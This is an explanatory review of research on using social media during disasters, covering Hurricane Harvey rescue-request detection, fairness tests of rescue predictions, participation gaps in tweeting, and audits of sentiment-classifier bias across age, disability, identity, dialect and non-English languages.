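When Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston in late August 2017, so many people called 911 that callers could not get through. Many posted their addresses on social media instead, and volunteers searched for these posts and sent help. Even an accurate mood index would have been little use to the volunteers, who needed to find particular people among millions of posts.

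Mihunov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Social media and volunteer rescue requests prediction with random forest*, later combined rescue requests from Twitter with a list that volunteers had compiled from social media and online forms. They searched 4.1 million original tweets from 27 to 31 August for Houston ZIP codes and removed by hand any that were not requests for rescue. The remaining 2,105 tweets contained 962 different addresses, and the volunteers' list had 1,229. Only 383 addresses were on both lists, so the combined total was 1,808.

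The small overlap suggests that both lists missed many people. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. The same method gives 962 × 1,229 ÷ 383, or about 3,100 addresses, of which some 1,300 would be on neither list. The method assumes that the lists are independent, but the volunteers also used social media, so the lists probably overlap more than independent ones would, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also counts only people who asked for help online.

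### Finding a rescue request among millions of posts

Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2022) built VictimFinder, a set of classifiers, to find such requests automatically. They trained and tested ten models on 3,191 Harvey tweets that people had labelled as rescue requests or not. According to Zou's *Empowering Disaster Response with Social Media and GeoAI*, the best model combined BERT with a convolutional neural network, which looks for informative combinations of neighbouring words. Its F1 score was 0.919, 10.6% better than the baseline.

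That score would be much lower on the full stream of posts. Mihunov and colleagues could identify about one rescue request in every 2,000 tweets they searched. At that rate, 3,191 tweets would contain one or two requests, so the VictimFinder test set must have had a far higher share. If one post in 2,000 were a request, a classifier that caught 92% of requests and wrongly flagged 1% of all other posts would make about 22 wrong flags for every request it caught.

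| Where the posts come from | Share that are requests | Share of flagged posts that are requests | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, for example | 33% | 98% | 0.95 |
| Harvey stream | 0.05% | 4.5% | 0.09 |

On the Harvey stream, the program would find about 1,940 of the 2,105 requests, along with about 41,000 false alarms. Volunteers could still use it, since they would have to read about 43,000 posts instead of 4.1 million. Searching for ZIP codes first would remove most of the false alarms, but it would also remove requests that gave only a street name.

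Under a yes-or-no label, a family on a roof and a family with a flooded garage also count as equally urgent if both ask for rescue. In the Incident Streams evaluations, which began in 2018 as part of the American Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), people labelled each tweet from past emergencies with information types, such as a request for search and rescue, and a priority of critical, high, medium or low. Competing programs had to predict both. With the priority scale, the organisers can penalise a program more for marking a critical post "low" than for marking it "high".

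Posts can also be sorted by topic, but topic is only a rough guide to urgency. Fan, Esparza and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial biases in crowdsourced data*, used a BERT model to sort hurricane tweets into damaged infrastructure, affected people, rescue and donations, and other relevant information. One example they give for rescue and donations is a church collecting dog and cat food for storm victims.

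### Sentiment scores as a guide to urgency

Some researchers have used sentiment classifiers to filter individual posts for urgency during crises, a use listed by Kraft and Usbeck (2022) in *The Ethical Risks of Analyzing Crisis Events on Social Media*. Few studies have directly tested how well this works. According to *A feasibility study of open-source sentiment analysis and text classification systems*, the published literature is unclear on whether established tools are useful on real crisis data.

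Word lists can score a desperate post as positive, as in the example of the relief trucks. The invented request "Please help. Two adults and a baby on the roof at 12 Elm Street." would score 0.61 on a VADER-style list that gave "please" and "help" +1.5 each and contained no other word from the post. An office that read the most negative posts first would reach this family near the end.

A classifier with fewer errors would still miss calm requests, like the one for insulin at the shelter. Suppose 50 of 10,000 posts are rescue requests, and a classifier labels 70% of the requests and 40% of all posts negative. Reading only the negative posts would cut the work from 10,000 posts to 4,000 but miss 15 of the 50 requests, which a dispatcher would probably not accept.

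If two posts each contain an address and a request for a boat, a volunteer might still reasonably use signs of panic to choose which to read first.

### A fairness test of rescue predictions

Mihunov and colleagues mapped the 1,808 requests onto the Houston region's 3,017 block groups, small census areas that usually have 600 to 3,000 people. Most of the region had flooded, but the requests came from only about 535 block groups. Three counties north of Houston's county had heavy flooding but few requests.

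Many of the mapped requests came from areas with high social vulnerability or few smartphones, probably because people posted on behalf of elderly or disabled relatives. But many other vulnerable areas had few requests or none.

An emergency office might train a model on such requests to decide where to send boats in the next flood. To test whether such a model would be unfair, Mihunov and colleagues built a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It predicted the number of requests per 1,000 households from data such as elevation, flood zones, the share of renters and the share of households without a computer.

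They then divided the block groups into a better-off quarter and the rest, using nine different measures in turn. Five were scores for social vulnerability and four were about phones, computers and internet access. For each division they tested three definitions of fairness:

- Independence: the model makes similar predictions for both groups.
- Separation: among areas with the same actual request rate, the predictions do not differ by group.
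- Sufficiency: among areas with the same predicted rate, the actual rates do not differ by group.

Each test gives a ratio close to 1 if the numbers contain no extra information about which group an area belongs to. For comparison, the researchers ran the same tests on a well-known dataset of Boston house prices, where they expected unfairness.

| Division | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
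|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey, overall vulnerability | 1.002 | 1.002 | 1.001 |
| Harvey, housing and transport | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.116 |
| Harvey, no computer or device | 1.001 | 1.001 | 1.003 |
| Boston, proportion of Black residents | 11.45 | 1.28 | 1.09 |

Mihunov and colleagues had expected the rescue model to be unfair but concluded that it was fair, apart from a slight deviation on housing and transport. This is limited reassurance, because the model explained only 19% of the variation in request rates, compared with 88% for the Boston model. A model that predicted the same rate everywhere would pass the independence and separation tests perfectly but would be useless for deciding where to send rescue boats.

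Another problem is that the tests compare predictions with the number of requests, not the number of people who needed rescue. Suppose two areas each have 20 stranded households per 1,000, but 10 of them post in the first area and only 2 in the second. A model that predicts 10 and 2 passes the separation and sufficiency tests perfectly, and a rescue office that follows it would send five times as many boats to the first area. The researchers trained the model only on block groups with at least one request, so the roughly 2,480 with none had no influence on it. They acknowledge that data may be missing, and suggest using indirect signs to estimate how many people needed help but could not reach volunteers.

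### Which places people talked about

Only about 1% of tweets carry coordinates, so Fan and colleagues studied the missing posts by counting tweets that mention a place, whoever wrote them. They collected 2 million tweets about 84 Houston neighbourhoods during Harvey and 57 North Carolina cities during Hurricane Florence in 2018. They compared places with more than 300 tweets to those with fewer.

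Places with more residents and more damage claims to the federal disaster agency got more attention. Differences in income, education, unemployment, language and the share of minority residents were not statistically significant. Fan and colleagues concluded that attention is independent of these factors.

That conclusion is too strong given the study's own averages. In Houston, the neighbourhoods that got more attention had a median income of $63,459 and a 71% share of minority residents, compared with $52,255 and 80% in the others. Given how much the neighbourhoods varied, gaps this large would appear by chance only about six to eight times in 100 if there were no real difference. That misses the usual cut-off of five in 100, but it is hardly evidence that there is no difference. In North Carolina, the income gap was in the same direction and larger, at about $16,000. With so few places,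 the study could have missed a real difference.

The link with population is more solid, but it is not really a bias towards big places, because larger neighbourhoods got slightly fewer tweets per resident. Total tweets in Houston grew with population to the power of 0.86, so a neighbourhood with twice as many people got about 1.8 times as many tweets. Population was also strongly linked to damage claims, so it is hard to tell whether tweet counts reflected damage or just the number of residents.

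### Crises that silence vulnerable people

It also matters where posts come from, because a neighbourhood can get plenty of attention while its own residents say nothing. Samuels (2020) compared tweets with coordinates in Houston before and during Harvey in *Mind the Gaps*, a doctoral dissertation in civil engineering. One chapter, written with the engineer John Taylor, tests whether the storm widened the gap on Twitter between vulnerable people and everyone else.

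Samuels and Taylor divided the region into hexagons of 5 square kilometres and estimated the percentage of each hexagon's residents who belonged to each of 13 vulnerable groups, such as disabled people, people over 65 and people in poverty. These groups often live in the same places, so the researchers combined the 13 percentages into a few independent components. They then measured how much of the variation in tweets per person these components explained.

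| Period | Variation in tweets per person explained by vulnerability |
|---|---|
| Average day before the storm | 9.7% |
| 25 August, first landfall | 33% |
| 27 August, second landfall and worst flooding | 41% |

Before the storm, vulnerability was only weakly related to where people tweeted. During the worst flooding the two were strongly related, and for most of the groups, areas where the group made up a higher share of residents had fewer tweets per person. People in areas with many apartments went from tweeting more than others to tweeting slightly less. The pattern faded slowly after landfall.

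The gap could have widened because vulnerable people tweeted less, because others tweeted more, or both. Another chapter suggests that both happened. The number of tweets in Houston peaked on 26 and 27 August, the same days that the most areas fell below their usual level. Samuels suggests that people may have lost internet access, for instance because the cafes and workplaces whose free Wi-Fi they relied on had closed. The data do not show which cause mattered most.

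Weighting posts by how much each district normally tweets would not be enough, because Samuels found that activity on normal days does not predict the gap in a crisis.

The study probably understates the problem because it excludes the places with the least presence on Twitter. Of 1,113 hexagons with residents, 661 had no tweets with coordinates in the weeks before the storm, and Samuels and Taylor removed them because tweeting there could not decline. Samuels also cites a study of Hurricane Sandy that found that half of the deaths occurred in an area with no Twitter activity.

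Silence can be a useful signal in itself. Samuels measured how far the number of tweets in each area had moved from normal:

deviation = (tweets during the storm − usual average) ÷ usual standard deviation

Samuels measured how far each area's tweet count moved from its usual level, in standard deviations. An area that usually has 20 tweets, with a standard deviation of 5, gets a deviation of −2 if it drops to 10. Samuels ranked areas by this deviation, with drops at the bottom, and then by the size of the change in either direction, and compared both rankings with damage to buildings. In the Florida Keys on the day Hurricane Irma arrived, the correlation with damage was −0.31 for the first ranking and 0.32 for the second. The places with the worst damage tended to have the biggest drops, so an office that sent crews to the busiest areas would have tended to send them to less damaged places.

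The effect was much weaker elsewhere. In Houston on 27 August the correlations were 0.08 and 0.12, and in Tampa neither correlation differed reliably from zero. Officials had also ordered people to leave the Keys, so many residents may have been tweeting from somewhere safer. A sudden silence is a good reason for an office to check on an area, but it does not show that people there are in trouble.

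### Reweighting the mood of the pandemic

Pollsters have a standard way to deal with groups that answer less often, which is to count each answer from those groups more heavily. Lin, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Sensing the pulse of the pandemic*, applied it to 4.8 million American tweets about COVID-19 from 2020 and 2021. They proceeded in four steps:

1. Score each tweet with VADER and average the scores for each user. A user with an average below −0.05 counts as negative.
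2. Estimate the user's gender and age group with M3, a neural network that looks at the profile picture, names and biography.
3. Give each of eight groups of gender and age a weight, its share of the population divided by its share of the Twitter users.
4. Calculate the percentage of negative users with these weights.

Women over 40 made up 25.31% of the population but only 9.43% of the Twitter users, so each of these users counts as 2.7 people (25.31 ÷ 9.43). People aged 19 to 29 made up 14.90% of the population but 35.35% of the users, so each counts as 0.4 people on average.

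These weights are large, but they changed the result very little. The average share of negative users across the states rose from 28.82% to 28.96%. The biggest increase was in Vermont, from 20.63% to 22.01%, though it was still the least negative state. The biggest decrease was in Texas, from 29.21% to 28.17%.

This is partly because two corrections cancelled out. Women over 40 and users aged 18 or under were both underrepresented, but the women were less negative than average, at 26%, and the young users were more negative, at 33% to 35%. Correcting for the women lowers the national figure by about half a point, and correcting for the young users raises it by about the same amount. In another disaster, the underrepresented groups might all differ from the average in the same direction.

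Lin and colleagues also could not test whether the new figures were closer to the truth, because they had no survey to compare them with. There is reason to doubt that the correction was complete. M3 got the age group right only 42% of the time on its English test set, while random guessing among four groups would be right about a quarter of the time. Putting many users in the wrong group makes the groups look more alike than they are, which shrinks the correction.

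The weight for young people is questionable too. Their 23.36% share of the population seems to include everyone from birth, so teenagers who tweet about COVID-19 also represent toddlers. In small states, the weights depend on very few people. Wyoming had 824 users, and if its women over 40 tweeted at the national rate, fewer than 80 of them represented a quarter of the state's population.

Above all, weighting by age and gender assumes that the people who post are typical of their group. A 60-year-old woman with a charged phone would count for 2.7 people, including women her age who had lost power. Most people's phones kept working during the pandemic, so this may have mattered less then than it would after a hurricane. Reweighting also had mixed results in the earlier comparisons with surveys, helping in Britain but barely helping in American counties.

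### Biased sentiment tools as a risk in disasters

Research on disasters and research on biased classifiers came together around 2020. Kraft and Usbeck credit Yang and colleagues (2020) with naming biased sentiment analysis as one of the main sources of bias in disaster informatics, the use of data and computing in disasters. They argue that researchers use sentiment classifiers to measure public emotion in crises and to filter posts for urgency, but that the available classifiers are largely socially biased. Because crises already hit disadvantaged people hardest, they argue, biased tools risk making this worse.

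As evidence for the second step, Kraft and Usbeck cite the test of 219 systems on the Equity Evaluation Corpus. They also mention that programs for detecting hate speech may rate African American English as more toxic than it is. Their position paper, presented at a workshop in Leipzig, includes no test of a sentiment classifier on disaster posts, so the argument shows that harm is possible, but not how likely or how large it is.

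Yang and colleagues also raise risks that are easier to connect with disasters. Wealthier areas produce more tweets, so programs that search for bursts of tweets may detect emergencies sooner there. Programs that find place names in posts also find people's names, and tests have shown that some recognise women's names less accurately. Yang and colleagues suspect that these programs have other social biases too. Programs that estimate flood depth from photographs, using the people in them for scale, may also be biased, since programs that recognise human features are less accurate for some groups.

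Classifier bias can be hard to tell from real differences in feeling. *Examine the effects of neighborhood equity on disaster situational awareness* (2020), a study of Hurricane Florence, reports that tweets from poor neighbourhoods were more likely to be negative than neutral, and that tweets from Black neighbourhoods could be less likely to be negative. The second finding surprised the researchers. Residents may have written more positively, or the classifier may have misread the way some of them write. Asking people from those neighbourhoods to label a few hundred of the tweets would help to separate these two explanations.

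Place names may matter more than personal names in these posts, because a request for rescue needs a location. The words that change in the Equity Evaluation Corpus refer to people. In *Understanding Social Biases Behind Location Names in Contextual Word Embedding Models*, Wu, Du and colleagues warn that programs like BERT can attach social associations to place names, and give emergency messages with swapped place names as an example. If the name of a poor district changes the score, it could affect nearly every urgent post from that district.

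Kraft and Usbeck recommend measuring accuracy separately for each group and publishing documentation of how the data and models were made. They also suggest giving minority and disadvantaged groups extra emphasis during development instead of aiming for a representative sample. That makes sense for urgency classification, where the aim is to miss nobody, but a mood index would have to undo the extra emphasis to describe the whole town. Kraft and Usbeck add that developers should be willing to abandon a tool if its risks are unavoidable.

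### How much each bias changes the result

Invented numbers can show where the warning matters most. Start with mention bias in a mood index. The average gaps between groups on the Equity Evaluation Corpus were at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a classifier lowers the valence of a post by 0.03 whenever it contains a certain kind of name, and 20% of the posts contain one. The average falls by

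0.03 × 0.20 = 0.006

If the true average is 0.45, the index shows 0.444. Ordinary day-to-day variation would hide a change that small.

Now take participation bias. Two districts have the same number of residents. The true valence is 0.3 in the poorer one and 0.6 in the richer one, so the average for the town is 0.45. The poorer district supplies 20% of the posts and the richer one 80%. Even a perfect classifier gives

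0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.54

The error is 0.09, fifteen times as large as the error from mention bias.

Samuels's findings suggest that each district's share of posts may also change during the storm. If the poorer district loses power and its share drops from 20% to 10%, the index rises from 0.54 to 0.57 even though nobody in the town feels any better. An official watching the index would see the mood improve just as the poorer district loses power.

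An office building a mood index should therefore worry about who is posting before names. The ratio of fifteen depends on the chosen numbers, and the participation error would be much smaller if the two districts had similar moods.

When volunteers sort individual posts, the full 0.03 can determine whether a post is read. Suppose a program scores each post's urgency from 0 to 1 and volunteers read only posts that score at least 0.70. A post that should score 0.71 but loses 0.03 because of a name gets 0.68, so nobody reads it.

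The number of posts this affects depends on how strict the cut-off is. Suppose 10,000 posts have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 2,000 of them contain a name that lowers the score by 0.03.

| Cut-off | Affected posts that volunteers should read | Affected posts that they do read | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1,000 | 940 | 6% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 140 | 30% |
| 0.95 | 100 | 40 | 60% |

The bias is the same in every row, but when volunteers can read only the top few hundred posts, a gap of 0.03 removes most of the affected group's posts from what they read. Real scores are rarely spread so evenly, and a program that clearly separated urgent posts from the rest would have few posts near the cut-off, so it would lose fewer of the group's posts. The 0.03 gap is also an average, and the largest gap between two sentences in the 2018 test was 0.34.

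The direction of the bias also matters. Most of the systems in that test gave sentences with African American names higher scores for fear and anger. If volunteers read the most fearful posts first, this bias would move posts with those names up the list and other posts down. If an office instead filtered out angry posts as complaints, the bias would remove more of the posts with those names. An emergency office would have to test its own program with its own cut-off to find out whom it overlooks.

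## Audits of age, disability, sexuality, religion, dialect and language, 2016 to 2024

The Equity Evaluation Corpus covers American first names and words for men and women. Disaster posts describe people in other ways too, because a rescuer may need to know that someone is 85, is blind or uses a wheelchair. From 2018 onwards, researchers tested for bias about age, disability and sexuality with the corpus's method, which swaps one term in a sentence and compares the scores. Others looked for author bias, such as misreading a dialect, and a few tested tools in languages other than English.

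### Words for age and disability

Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, took 121 sentences containing "old", "older" or "oldest" from a community of older bloggers and made a copy of each with "young", "younger" or "youngest" instead. They ran both versions through 15 sentiment tools, including VADER, SentiStrength and EmoLex, the word list that Desai and colleagues later used to select hurricane tweets. One sentence that mentioned an old guy a few feet from the tide line scored less positively than the same sentence about a young guy.

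Their main result is an odds ratio of 1.66, which they describe as a 66% greater chance of a positive score for the "young" sentences. If a tool had labelled 25 sentences positive and 50 neutral, that ratio would raise the positive ones to 34, an increase of about a third, not 66%. The swap had no clear effect on negative labels. The 1.66 applies mainly to tools that use word lists. For tools that learned from labelled examples, the same statistical model multiplies it by 0.59, which leaves almost no effect. Tested individually, only four of the 15 tools were significantly more likely to call the "young" sentences positive, and one was more likely to call them negative.

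To look for a cause, Díaz and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on more than a million tweets, labelled by the smileys in them. On average, it gave the "young" sentences a 0.067 higher probability of being positive than the "old" ones. When they removed the 13,781 tweets containing "old" or "young" and retrained it, the gap fell to 0.006. The gap was almost certain to shrink, because the retrained classifier had no weight for either word. A classifier built on word vectors would still connect "old" to the words near it. In one set of vectors, moving "stubborn" towards "old" gave "obstinate", while moving it towards "young" gave "courageous".

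All the sentences came from one blogging community that often discusses ageing, so the results may not apply to other posts. Swapping an age word can also produce a sentence nobody would write. *BTC-SAM* (2025), a later set of test sentences written by language models, includes a sentence about a teenager who keeps to the rituals he has followed "all his life".

Results for disability depend heavily on the phrase and the tool. In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) replaced "he" or "she" in 1,000 Reddit sentences with each of 56 phrases, such as "a deaf person". In 2019 they scored the sentences with a Google sentiment model that returns values from −1 to +1. The score fell by an average of 0.04 for phrases that American guidelines recommend and 0.06 for phrases they advise against.

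The phrase "a person without a disability" lowered the score by 0.05, so most of the average drop probably comes from replacing a pronoun with a long phrase. Some phrases had a much larger effect, with "a person with Down's syndrome" lowering the score by 0.14 and "an invalid" by 0.27.

Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that the words that often appear near mentions of disability may explain such effects. In online comments that mention mental illness, words about homelessness, guns and drugs are unusually common, and a model trained on such text may apply the association when it scores a post offering counselling to flood victims. Hutchinson and colleagues tested only English phrases and relied on American norms about which ones are polite.

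*Automated Ableism* (Venkit, Srinath and Wilson, 2023) compared VADER, Google's service, the free program TextBlob, and DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, on the same sentences. The researchers wrote ten templates, such as "I have a [group] friend", and filled them with disability terms, terms for people without disabilities, and ordinary adjectives. This gave 1,920 sentences, including a control set with no group term. The table shows how much a single term changed the average score on a scale from −1 to +1.

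| Term | VADER | TextBlob | DistilBERT | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention deficit disorder | −0.57 | 0.00 | −0.38 | −0.04 |
| Depression | −0.47 | 0.00 | −0.31 | −0.11 |
| Blind | −0.32 | −0.45 | −0.26 | −0.02 |
| Deaf | +0.01 | −0.34 | −0.31 | −0.02 |
| Autistic | +0.01 | −0.19 | −0.34 | −0.02 |

An office that ranked posts by VADER score would therefore treat "there is a blind man alone at number 12" as more negative than the same post about a deaf man. With TextBlob, mentioning either disability would lower the post's score, and with Google's service neither would change it much.

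Venkit and colleagues conclude that all the tools are biased because they learned negative associations during training. VADER has no training stage, so this can't explain its results. A more likely explanation is that its word list includes "depression" and "blind" but not "deaf". A low value is defensible for "depression", which often reports bad news, but harder to justify for "blind". The conclusion is also weak for Google's service, whose score fell by an average of 0.04 with clinical terms and 0.05 with ordinary adjectives such as "big" and "new".

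DistilBERT's average drop for clinical terms was 0.13, but in the template "They are parents of a [group] child", its mean score was +0.95 with terms for people without disabilities and −0.92 with clinical terms. That template contains no emotion word, and gaps also tended to be larger in neutral sentences in the 2018 test of 219 systems. A group word may therefore affect scores most in short factual posts, which are common in a disaster.

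Results were similar on real posts. When Venkit and colleagues put the same terms into 4,201 sentences from Twitter and Reddit, VADER's average score was −0.27 with clinical terms and 0.02 with terms for people without disabilities. The study covers only English.

### Identity terms and famous names

The clearest disagreement between tools about the direction of bias came in a test of queer identity terms. In *Potential Pitfalls With Automatic Sentiment Analysis*, Ungless, Ross and Belle (2023) used ten templates from the Equity Evaluation Corpus and 30 identity terms, alone and in combination, to make 29,472 sentences. They tested commercial services from Google, Amazon and IBM, and three tools based on word lists: LIWC, VADER and AFINN, which averages word values between −5 and +5.

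| Tool | Queer compared with non-queer identities | Queer women compared with queer men |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Higher (−0.22 against −0.25) | Lower (−0.25 against −0.20) |
| Amazon | Less often negative | Slightly lower |
| IBM | Higher (−0.41 against −0.44) | No clear difference |
| LIWC | Lower | No difference |
| VADER, AFINN | No overall pattern | No overall pattern |

Ungless and colleagues had predicted that every tool would score queer identities lower, but only LIWC did. LIWC has no negative value for any of the terms. It scores them lower because it reports emotion words as a share of all words. In "This woman feels happy", one word in four is positive, or 25%. In "This transgender lesbian woman feels happy", the share is one in six, or 17%. People usually leave majority identities unstated, so descriptions of minorities are longer and score lower. A post that takes several words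 to explain that a neighbour uses an oxygen machine would score lower for the same reason.

The Google and Amazon results can mislead in a different way. Adding "gay", "queer", "straight" or "asexual" didn't change Google's scores at all, and Amazon gave identical scores to "two-spirit", "non-binary" and "latinx". Ungless and colleagues suspect that the companies set their systems to ignore a list of terms, but they couldn't inspect the systems to confirm it. Less common terms still changed the scores. *TL;DR Queerphobia in Sentiment Analysis* (2023), a summary for general readers, gives "demisexual" and "same gender loving" as examples. The commercial systems scored "same gender loving" as if the word "loving" expressed affection, an error that a classifier based on a word list would also make.

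A buyer who tested a few well-known terms would probably conclude that such a service was fair. Kiritchenko and Mohammad warned in 2018 that developers could get around a test in this way. Thirty terms are also only a sample, and templates combine them in ways that people rarely write.

Names of public figures can also change a sentiment score. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) took 1,000 comments from each of four collections, from Facebook, Reddit and a fitness forum, and replaced a pronoun in each comment with the names of controversial celebrities and politicians. The sentiment model they tested, which they don't identify, scored "I hate Katy Perry" at −0.1 and "I hate Rihanna" at −0.6 on a scale from −1 to +1.

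In an average comment, the scores for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring names differed by 0.36 to 0.42, depending on the collection. These figures are not directly comparable with the average gaps of at most 0.03 in the 2018 test, because the distance between extremes grows with the number of names on the list. The standard deviation across names, a fairer measure of the typical effect, was 0.07 to 0.08. The scale here is twice as wide as a scale from 0 to 1, on which the deviation would be about 0.04.

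Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that a name can legitimately change a sentence's sentiment, since comparing someone to Hitler is different from comparing them to Gandhi. But a complaint about slow relief should score the same whichever governor it mentions. If a study compares public mood after two hurricanes under different presidents, the difference it finds could come partly from how the classifier scores the presidents' names. Storms have first names too, so a classifier might apply whatever it has learned about "Maria" to nearly every post about the hurricane, though none of these audits tested for this.

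### Dialect, gender and non-native English

All the tests so far measure mention bias. Author bias is harder to test because researchers need texts by members of each group and a trustworthy label for every text.

The early work on dialect tested language software other than sentiment classifiers. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), Su Lin Blodgett, Lisa Green and Brendan O'Connor matched geotagged tweets with census data on the race of local residents and used the results to build a model that recognises language typical of African American English. Existing programs that identify the language of a text were more likely to misclassify tweets typical of African American English as non-English than tweets typical of white users. Existing programs that analyse grammar also did worse on the African American English tweets.

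Language filter errors affect mood indices because many studies keep only English posts before scoring them. Suppose two neighbourhoods send 1,000 posts each, and the filter wrongly discards 200 from one and 50 from the other. The first neighbourhood's share of the index falls from 50% to 46%, even if the sentiment classifier makes no errors. The method is limited because it infers dialect from where people live, and many Black Americans don't write in African American English on Twitter.

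Later tests ran the sentiment tools VADER, TextBlob and Flair, a neural program, on web posts and spoken English. The tools misread expressions that Black speakers have reclaimed. A word list gives an insult the same negative value even when friends use it warmly, so this error should make Black users look angrier or sadder than they are. It can't explain the surprising result from Hurricane Florence, where tweets from Black neighbourhoods seemed less negative, because it would have pushed the scores the other way.

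Other communities also reverse the meaning of some words. Ungless and colleagues point out that "sickening" is high praise among Black and Latino queer speakers. A program that ignores identity terms cannot use them to tell which meaning applies. Older bloggers in the study of age use "gray" with pride. Usage also varies by topic. Cambridge Judge Business School's *How politics can distort the analysis of sentiment on Twitter* reports that people often use "justice" and "democracy" on Twitter to criticise a situation, so a word list that treats them as positive would misread posts during unrest.

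Customer reviews avoid the problem of labeling sentiment, because the star rating shows what the customer thought. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), a survey of the field, reports Thelwall's 2018 finding that sentiment tools are somewhat less accurate on reviews by men than on reviews by women. Thelwall attributes this to men expressing feelings in less explicit words. He tested one word-list program on hotel and restaurant reviews, where people have a reason to be clear about their opinion.

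A gap like this can do little harm to an index. Suppose 30% of both men's and women's posts are negative, and a classifier catches 65% of the men's negative posts and 75% of the women's, while wrongly flagging 15% of each group's other posts. The measured negative share is then 30% for men and 33% for women. If men's share of the posts rises from 40% to 60%, the index drops by 0.6 points. But a direct comparison of men's and women's distress would show the full three-point difference, which could mislead a counselling service.

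Non-native speakers may face a similar problem. They tend to choose English words that resemble words in their own language, so a French speaker is more likely than a German speaker to write "fatigue" instead of "weariness". Zhiltsova, Caton and Mulwa built the Cognate Equity Evaluation Corpus to test this in *Mitigation of Unintended Biases against Non-Native English Texts in Sentiment Analysis*. Each pair of sentences has the form "Talking about [object] made me feel [emotion]". One sentence uses an English noun of French, Spanish or Italian origin, such as "deficit", and the other uses a common synonym, such as "shortage".

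They ran the sentences through VADER, AFINN, TextBlob and SentimentR, a word-list tool for the statistics language R. SentimentR gave the two members of a pair different scores in 133 of 292 French pairs and 6 of 32 Spanish pairs. TextBlob did so in only 19 of the French pairs. None of the tools showed any bias on the 45 Italian pairs, because none of those words was on their lists. A tool can therefore pass the test by having fewer words on its list. SentimentR has the longest list, with 11,710 entries, so it has more chances to score two synonyms differently.

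Zhiltsova and colleagues repaired the lists by giving each word the value of its synonym. The differences then disappeared in sentences with negative emotions, which was inevitable because the team tested the repair on the same pairs. The corpus has only one template and no text by actual learners. Native speakers also say "deficit", so the result shows that synonyms have inconsistent values, but not how much worse the tools do on a French resident's posts.

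### Sentiment tools outside English

Most datasets for testing fairness in language software are only in English, according to *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), but disasters also affect people who speak other languages. For *Bias Beyond English* (2023), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues worked with native speakers to adapt the Equity Evaluation Corpus to Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German. Simple translation would not have worked, because swapping "he" for "she" in Spanish can change the endings of other words. All four versions test for gender bias. The German and Japanese versions also use words for ethnic minorities and immigrants, and the Spanish version uses first names typical of immigrants.

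Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained classifiers in each language to rate Amazon reviews from one to five stars. Some were support vector machines that used only word counts, and others started from BERT. They measured bias as the average score for sentences about men or the majority minus the average for matching sentences about women or the minority, so it can range from −4 to +4. They use 0.12 as a reference point because it is 3% of the four-point difference between one and five stars, comparable to the largest average gaps in the 2018 test. A classifier would reach 0.12 if it rated 12 of every 100 sentences about the minority one star lower than the matching sentences about the majority, and the rest the same.

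The word-counting classifiers were the most biased in every language, and the English models tended to be less biased than the others. Gender bias was often against men. The classifiers also made quite different errors that the averages did not show. When the test changed the group in a sentence from the majority to a minority, the German word-counting classifier switched from very positive to very negative, while the BERT version more often moved from neutral to negative.

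The word-counting baseline in the 2018 test had only tiny racial gaps, but that test used names. The German test uses words like "Turk", which might well appear in the training reviews. Its wording may also exaggerate the gap, because it contrasts "the conversation with him" with "the conversation with the Turk", and mentioning nationality for no reason can itself sound hostile. The translators came from Japan, Germany, Spain and mainland China, so the results may not hold for other varieties of these languages, such as Latin American Spanish.

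After an earthquake in a country with few labelled texts, researchers often have no classifier in the local language. They commonly take a model that has learned from general text in many languages, train it on labelled English, and use it directly on the target language. *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez, 2023) tested this approach on the same sentences in five languages, including English. The transferred models were at least as biased as models built for the target language alone, even though their English training data contained more than ten times as many reviews.

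To find the source of the bias, researchers also trained the multilingual model on reviews in the target language. Any increase in bias at that step must have come from the multilingual text. Bias rose in most cases, with a very large increase for ethnic minorities in German. For immigrants in Spanish and gender in Chinese, the bias came from the English reviews.

On average, no model favoured the ethnic minority or immigrant group, though some were close to neutral. Gender bias varied in direction. Multilingual models had more gender bias than single-language ones in English, Chinese and Japanese, which have little or no grammatical gender, but less in Spanish and German, which have more. "Distilled" models, which are smaller and learn to imitate a larger one, had less racial bias but scored about one point lower on F1 (on a scale of 100) and sometimes had more gender bias. All the training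 reviews came from Amazon, and nobody measured the effect of these biases on a real use such as a mood index.

Such errors could matter in Bengali, because Bangladesh and eastern India flood often. In *The "Colonial Impulse" of Natural Language Processing* (2024), Das and colleagues audited every Bengali sentiment tool on GitHub and the Python package index, where programmers share free software. They compared sentences with similar meaning and structure that expressed different religious, national and gender identities. The tools gave inconsistent results for the same sentences. They also favoured some identities over others, and their scores depended on how a sentence expressed the identity.

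In Bengali, Muslims usually call water *pani* and Hindus usually call it *jol*, so an ordinary post about a flood may reveal the writer's religious community. If a tool scored these two words differently, it would shift the scores of almost every post from one community, whereas in English, words that name a group appear in only some posts. A map of the flood would then show a difference in mood along religious lines. The audit covered freely available tools and did not test commercial services that also handle Bengali.

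### What an emergency office could have bought

Three of these audits tested commercial products that a disaster analyst could have bought. Hutchinson and colleagues and Venkit and colleagues both tested Google's service, and Ungless and colleagues tested Google, Amazon, IBM and LIWC. Only Google's service has several results to compare, and the differences below are on its scale from −1 to +1.

| Comparison | Difference in Google's average score |
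|---|---|
| Recommended disability phrases minus "a person without a disability" | +0.01 |
| Clinical disability terms minus terms for people without disabilities | −0.02 |
| Queer minus non-queer identities | +0.03 |
| Queer women minus queer men | −0.05 |

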